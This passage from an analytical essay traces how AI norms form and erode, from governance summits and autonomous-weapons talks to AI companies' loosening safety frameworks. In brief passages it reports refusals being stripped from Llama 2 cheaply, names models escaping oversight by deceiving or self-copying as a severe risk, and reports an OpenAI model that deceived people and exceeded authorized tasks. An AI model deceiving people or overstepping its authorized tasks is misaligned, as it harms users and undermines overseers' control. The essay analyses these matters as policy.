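Several companies let anyone download the weights of their models, which are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. Users of a hosted model can't do this, but its developer can. Building a rule into a hosted model therefore moves the decision about whether the rule applies from millions of users to one company, which will keep the rule only as long as it has reasons to.

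Standards bodies can take such decisions out of one company's hands, but interested parties can influence them too. In 2006 the American standards agency approved a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had helped to design. Cryptographers warned a year later that it could contain a back door, yet the security company RSA kept it as the default in one of its products, so customers who never changed the setting used a suspect generator for years. The standards agency withdrew it only in 2014, after the Snowden leaks.

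The European Union has left much of the detail of its AI Act to private standards organizations, whose committees include experts from the companies the standards will affect. Hennessy and Mügge show in *European standardization in flux* that European Commission officials have nonetheless joined working-group discussions to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. That may protect the public interest, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that it could also damage trust in the standards system. Governments also compete for influence over the standards. Tripathi (2025), in the master's thesis *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, finds that democracies have got rights language into most new AI standards, while proposals that favour state control persist in areas such as surveillance.

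Lessig worried that governments could avoid responsibility by regulating through code, since people may not notice a rule they never consciously obey. Even when engineers discuss a rule openly, few of the people it affects take part. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) objects that crawling also helps people find, preserve and study information online. Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions provoked by AI companies will hurt academic researchers and other non-commercial users.

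An embedded rule can cause unintended harm that is hard to correct. In 2018 the web designer Eric Meyer described how encryption affected people in rural Uganda who shared a slow and limited satellite connection. They had relied on a local computer to store copies of popular pages, but it could not store encrypted ones this way. A legislature could have written an exemption into a law, but browser makers can't easily exempt one village without weakening protection for others, because the village's computer intercepts traffic in much the same way as a spy would.

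### Norms that nobody declared

Engineers may also create norms without meaning to, if Bode and Huelss are right that routine practice can define what counts as appropriate. The main historical example is air defence, which Bode and Tom Watts examined in 2021. For decades, navies and armies have used systems such as Phalanx and Patriot that can detect, classify and fire at incoming objects while a person supervises. The operator may have only seconds to object and little idea how the computer reached its conclusion. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Armed forces still continued to treat such supervision as adequate human control, although no treaty had established this standard. Governments then brought that assumption to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where several wanted any new rule to exempt existing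 systems.

The difficulty with this argument is telling a norm from a habit. Frequent use alone would not make a practice a norm under Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. Armies might use Patriot this way because missiles are fast, without thinking the operator's small role is proper. Bode and Huelss's case is stronger where manuals, training and accident inquiries treat the practice as the standard a competent operator should meet.

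Something similar may be happening with AI agents. Programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent can approve each action or let the agent act without approval. In February 2026 the company reported that new users let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may be overseeing it by stepping in rather than by approving each action. If other users and employers come to see this way of working as the competent one, a later rule requiring a person to approve every action will have to displace an existing norm.

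## Governments' attempts to set AI norms

While engineers and users decide in practice how much freedom to give AI agents, governments have been trying to agree on rules for AI by signing texts. They have produced at least one major declaration a year since 2023, nearly all of them voluntary. The critical states are the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading models. Russia is also critical for military AI.

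### Four summits

| Summit | Endorsers | Critical states missing | What the text asks for | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Joint study of risks, with policies left to each country | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Proposals on "severe" risks before the next summit | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | United States | Broad principles | None |
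| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organizations | None | Voluntary platforms and guidelines | None |

At the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley Park in England, Britain persuaded the United States and China to support the same declaration. It warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but it left each country to choose its own policies.

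Ministers were more specific the following May, when they named two severe risks in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One was a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

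The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. France had broadened the agenda and wanted to attract investment. *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS) counts 61 signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025), while a British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

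Both countries returned to endorse the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, including China and Russia, and two international organizations. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, according to ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That brought the total to 89 of the United Nations' 193 members, or 46 per cent, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms might reach a tipping point.

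But the New Delhi Declaration required almost nothing of its endorsers. The short text uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which agreements attract more members as they require less. However, India had chosen development and access to AI as its themes, so the absence of "safety" and "risk" doesn't prove that governments have stopped worrying about safety.

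### Military AI

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test their military AI, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text, published in November.

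The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

| Text | Endorsers | Critical states missing | Precision | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia | Moderate | None, though endorsers hold meetings |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Russia | Low | None |
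| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | China, Russia | Low | None |
| US-Chinese nuclear statement, 2024 | 2 | Russia | High, but on one decision only | None |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | United States, China, Russia | Moderate | None |

The third REAIM summit was the first whose text neither the United States nor China supported, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed on the day (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). More signed later, and the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 names. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

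Strict wording can't explain much of the fall in support. The new text, REAIM (2026), is more practical than its predecessors. It recommends risk assessments before use, records that investigators can follow, and an official in each country to coordinate responsible use of AI. But it often recommends only that states "consider" or "encourage" such steps, and it sets no deadlines. It also omits three of the five main recommendations from an expert commission that REAIM had set up, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS puts more weight on the summit's postponement from 2025 and on worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe. If that is right, support for a declaration can depend as much on which other states take part as on its content.

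The United States and China made their most specific AI promise to each other in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had rejected the second REAIM text, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, as Just Security reported. That language covered every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision, which could include early-warning and targeting systems. The Lima statement covers only the final decision, which neither government had shown any wish to hand to a machine.

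The Lima promise is therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It could become deeper if faster missiles left leaders too little time to decide for themselves. Nuclear powers have also shown little support for a wider rule. RSIS notes that in 2025, only a year after Lima, every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks.

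### The talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons had more support than any of these declarations, and in 2023 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the target for concluding one. The main test was a review conference in November 2026 of the weapons convention that the landmine campaigners had left thirty years before. Guterres asked delegates to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

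A clear majority of delegations initially backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how that mandate was weakened. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions" but whose legal force was undecided. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and under the new text experts would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

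Experts will work on rules for autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the rules should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

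Majorities in other forums can't override that veto. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a fairly typical vote, but Assembly resolutions aren't binding. The United States supported the first two resolutions but voted against the third in 2025.

Supporters could now leave the convention, as Løvold recommends. JURIST cites a campaign count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That is more than the roughly 60 that backed the landmine ban shortly before its cascade, although some of the 98 are only open to negotiating. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort in Geneva and might take the role Canada played in the landmine ban.

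A separate treaty would probably lack the United States and Russia, as the landmine treaty does. It would also face worse military conditions than the landmine treaty did. Armies were becoming less sure that they needed mines in the 1990s, but Deen reports that they are deploying more autonomous weapons, especially drones, in several current wars. Older rules on aircraft and submarines failed when those weapons similarly became more valuable.

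### The Brussels effect

The European Union passed a law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as the social scoring of citizens, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and for the developers of general-purpose models. Regulators can fine companies up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover for the worst violations. The Act is far more precise than any summit declaration and is backed by monitoring and penalties, but neither the United States nor China took part in adopting it.

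European AI rules might still change what companies in other countries do. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through the market the "Brussels effect". In her account, it requires a large market, a regulator that can enforce rules, strict standards, and customers who can't easily move elsewhere. Companies must also find it difficult or expensive to make a separate version for Europe. They then follow the European rule everywhere, without any campaign or treaty, and may press their own governments to impose it on local competitors.

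In a simple version of this argument, a company that stays in Europe will follow a European rule worldwide if

*D* > *L*,

where *D* is the cost of keeping a separate European version and *L* is what the company would lose by following the rule in other countries too. Suppose a rule affects how a company trains a model. Training a second model costs $50 million, and using the compliant one everywhere loses $20 million in sales. The company will train only the compliant model. Now suppose a rule requires a chatbot to display a label, which the company can switch on for European users for $100,000. If the label would lose it $2 million elsewhere, it will show the label only in Europe.

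In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the draft Act to spread both through companies and through imitation by other governments. They thought the effect on companies was especially likely for high-risk systems made by large American technology firms. Some imitation seems to have followed. South Korea's AI law, for example, sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses.

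Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. If many companies followed its example, the European rule would spread less and European users would lose access to products.

The EU has also softened its approach since Siegmann and Anderljung wrote. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed companion law to the Act, on liability for harm caused by AI. That July, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. In November the Commission proposed postponing most duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

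A delay weakens the Brussels effect even if the rule never changes. A company that expects a duty to be delayed or weakened has less reason to redesign its product worldwide, and a foreign government has less reason to copy a law that the EU is still revising. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to be strong for the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which the Commission wanted to postpone. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models started on time in 2025, so they are a better test of whether European rules spread.

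### Red lines and the Manchester Compact

Campaigners have tried to speed up agreement on a global rule by setting a deadline. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should permit, with robust enforcement. Their suggested examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. Like the landmine campaign, they demanded complete bans, but their call covered many separate dangers instead of one recognizable object. By early December 2026, none of the texts described here came close to meeting these demands.

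Britain made the latest proposal on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
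- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The middle two of the four headings could become testable duties, because an outsider can check whether a company reported an incident or let an inspector in. The first is a goal that engineers don't yet know how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and their quality will matter more than the headings.

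The G20 is a sensible forum for setting AI norms because it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. But it works by consensus, so the critical states can weaken the text as they did in Geneva. The G20 also endorsed the 2015 rule against stealing commercial secrets online, and accusations of cheating soon followed. The US government has its own voluntary accord with AI companies and may see little need for another.

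Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Passing a law first could set an example for other countries, as Belgium's early landmine ban did, but it might place a burden on British companies that their rivals did not face.

Governments don't even agree on where to hold these discussions. In November 2026 a United Nations committee voted by only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the organization's role in talks on non-military AI (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The United States and the European Union objected, though both had endorsed the New Delhi text nine months earlier.

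### Whether soft commitments add up

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that the growing number of declarations does harm, and compares it to printing money without producing more goods. The first declaration on a subject can set an agenda, and the second may reinforce it. But when many follow without enforcement, governments and companies learn to expect no consequences. They keep signing because signing is easy and refusing may look bad, but they change little. The public sees the activity and assumes that somebody is in charge, so there is less pressure for a real law.

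Floridi doesn't object to all voluntary texts. He calls them "iterative" if they lead towards binding rules and "substitutive" if they take their place. He suggests looking for four features in a draft: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding text, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring. He considers a text with none of them almost certainly substitutive, and he puts all four summit declarations in this category. He makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members review one another's policies.

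This is a little unfair to the Seoul summit, where ministers set themselves a specific task and a target date. But the Paris statement did not address that task, and no one faced consequences. Missing the deadline probably made the next promise less credible than a vague text would have.

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the best-known case for the opposing view, arguing that voluntary agreements let governments learn and compromise, and can be a step towards binding law. The torture treaty is some evidence for this, since the General Assembly adopted it nine years after a non-binding declaration against torture in 1975. Floridi accepts that decades of voluntary principles shaped Europe's data protection law, and that the AI Act grew partly out of non-binding work he took part in. But he replies that Europe had a dominant regulator, a specific event that prompted action, and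 a well-defined subject, which global AI policy mostly lacks. The torture treaty also had no dominant regulator behind it, although its subject was much clearer than "AI".

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened the one binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. Its drafting committee started work in 2022, before the Bletchley summit, so the treaty did not originate with the summits. It also exempts national security and gives governments wide discretion over how they apply it to companies. California fits Abbott and Snidal's argument better. In 2025 it began turning a voluntary promise from the Seoul summit into law by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

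Floridi says that evidence of declarations making binding agreements more likely would disprove his argument. Four summits are too few to provide it. Suppose an observer has no idea how often declarations lead to enforcement and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* declarations without enforcement, the chance that the next one will bring it is

1/(*n* + 2).

That is 1/2 before the first summit and 1/6 after the fourth, which is the loss of credibility that Floridi describes. Now suppose that each declaration prepares the ground for the next, so that the chance of enforcement rises from 5 to 10, 15 and 20 per cent. The chance of four failures in a row is still

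0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.58.

The record so far therefore fits either view.

The behaviour of the critical states suggests that declarations have not lost all their value. The United States refused the Paris text, China refused the REAIM one, and Russian diplomats stayed up until half past three to remove the word "negotiate". Governments still treat wording as something that could restrain them later. They also sign readily when the wording is harmless, as they did in New Delhi, which supports Floridi's complaint about what most declarations now contain.

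His four signs leave the Manchester Compact's prospects uncertain. Incident reports and independent checks would give identifiable companies duties and provide some monitoring, but Britain has not proposed a timetable for making any of the compact binding.

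## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

AI companies' safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what models can do, already include some of what Britain wants from developers, such as disclosing risks and letting outsiders check them. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily while competing for customers, so the frameworks' record is some of the best evidence on whether early AI rules last.

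### From one company to a legal duty

The first framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its own models were at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Each level required stronger security and testing than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

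OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A few days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

| Date | Step | Companies | Basis |
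|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | 1 | Own choice |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | 2 | Own choice |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | 3 | Own choice |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16, later 20 | Promise to governments |
| March 2025 | Frameworks published so far | 12 | Mostly the Seoul promise |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Law |
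| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Large developers | Law |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act due to take effect | Large developers | Law |

Imitation explains only part of this apparent norm cascade. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months. Both companies had other reasons to act. The evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, was promoting the idea and had helped Anthropic write its policy. The British government had also asked leading developers for such policies before the Bletchley summit. After the Seoul summit, the deadline seems to have mattered more than other companies' example. At least half of the twelve frameworks METR had counted by March 2025 came out in the weeks around the Paris summit. None of the twelve came from the three Chinese signatories,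 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not signed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how rivals might come to imitate each other's responsible practices. He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then "become much more interested" in the practice, a process he calls a "race to the top". The mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company. It should work best for practices that recruits value and that don't slow a company down much.

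The frameworks became a legal duty from 2025, so having one was no longer good evidence that a company believed in the norm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. In Europe, companies can show that they meet their duties by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still binds both companies.

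The laws mostly require companies to have a framework and leave much of its content to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where these duties begin, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law did not require such a promise.

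### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
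| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No excuse for Anthropic to accept the same risk | A reason not to promise restraint alone |
| Standard for more advanced models | A higher safety level, mostly undefined | A "strong argument" that risk is contained, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, public goals, and outside review in some cases |

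The second row shows the clearest reversal. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, the company considered whether other companies' dangerous models could justify lower safeguards. It ruled this out to avoid a "race to the bottom", the same danger it now says could result from acting alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. That situation may seldom last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

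In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until it matches them. In Granovetter's terms, this is the highest possible threshold, because one careless rival releases Anthropic from the promise. Suppose there are five rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all five do is

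0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

Anthropic would also need to know that other companies had met the condition, and it admits that it will often lack this information. If every company made its restraint conditional in this way, no company would have promised to go first, and they might all hold back or none might.

The 2026 text completed a gradual change. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. From October 2024, the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, so the exception for careless rivals spread between companies much as the frameworks had.

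Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, so they can be sorted by whether they tightened or loosened its safety commitments, as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposed. The early revisions did both. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, but it also doubled the time allowed between some full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help states build weapons, but dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before reaching the one below.

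The May 2025 revision only loosened the rules. About a week before Anthropic first had to meet its level 3 security standard, it removed the standard's requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect it. That may be right, but the timing is what one would expect if the company relaxed a rule as it became burdensome. The February 2026 rewrite removed the duty to stop and added duties to study and publish.

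### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused while others continued, the company says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

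Anthropic also found that its thresholds were unclear in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade other companies or governments to act on such uncertain evidence.

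Finally, one company might be unable to implement some of the future safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

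These are serious arguments, and the last one has some force. A company that openly withdraws a promise does less damage to the meaning of its other promises than one that keeps the words and redefines them, as the American lawyers did with torture. But the argument about rivals applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic rejected it. The difference by 2026 was that the company was closer to having to sacrifice something to keep its promise. Anthropic wrote that year that the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen", so the promise ended before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

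### How critics reacted

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The most prominent criticism came nine months later. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers were referring to the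 February revision, and also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the new policy and explained it at length. Still, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories included safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and founders of other AI companies, who may have had commercial motives. Lawrence Lessig and Christopher Kutz, the philosopher who wrote *How Norms Die*, also signed.

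Criticism on this scale supports a norm, by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's measures. The statement accepts that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company. Breaking promises should damage a company's reputation, because otherwise promises would mean nothing. But if the company that promised the most attracts the most criticism, others may promise less. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, so the statement evidently did not deter investors.

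### Restraint without a promise

Two companies later held back anyway. One was OpenAI, which in September 2026 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

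This is fairly good evidence that internal standards can stop a product, because the model was nearly ready to sell. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop it. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had already caused several public incidents that year. The sacrifice was also brief, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

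On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

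Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Both judgements can be right. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead, but the date on which somebody builds a dangerous model depends on every company, and the others kept working. Anthropic was also continuing research on a smaller scale. The estimate supports the company's own argument that acting alone achieves little, although it doesn't count any effect of Anthropic's example on rivals.

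Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors did not object to the delay, because it covers only early trading and Amodei announced other measures in the same essay. One was that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. He wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

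Staff pressure may have contributed to this caution. Earlier in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and that some in the industry thought it led to earlier training pauses at the two companies. If professions help to maintain norms, as Finnemore and Sikkink argue, engineers who can easily find work elsewhere are well placed to do so.

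In November, Anthropic voluntarily did something it had refused to promise in February. The delay is evidence that its leaders still care about the norm's purpose. But a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on such restraint as it could on a binding rule, and a later chief executive could end it without breaking any promise. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf points out that when Amodei first called for slower progress, in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

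### Pressure from the American government

The US government has pushed companies both to loosen and to tighten their rules. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

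Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. It said the agreement contained similar limits, but critics doubted that these were as strong because the agreement also allowed all lawful uses.

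Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation that the Defense Department had made under a separate law. This left Anthropic excluded from the department's contracts but able to work with other agencies. Neither court had yet made a final decision on whether the government had acted legally.

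Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and weapons in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause, even though keeping the limits was expensive and a competitor was ready to take its place. The limits were easier to defend than the promise. They named particular uses, so both sides knew what would break them, whereas nobody could say for certain when a model had crossed a capability threshold. They also built on older norms about privacy and human control of weapons, and they affected one customer, while a pause would have held up the company's whole business.

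By September the government was asking for more safeguards. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though the same article quotes the phrase "morally binding". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarised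 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord now has deadlines, unlike most international declarations on AI. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company could pick an auditor whose methods suit it, then argue that the standards should match those methods.

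### Regress, replacement or no test yet

Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause unilaterally is a case of norm regress. Percy and Sandholtz might call it modification, since Anthropic still says that the danger calls for safeguards and recommends strict ones to the industry. But a recommendation to the industry is a poor substitute for a duty on a particular company. No law or agreement replaced Anthropic's promise. California requires a company to follow its framework but does not require the framework to say when the company must stop, and the Seoul promise lets each company set its own thresholds.

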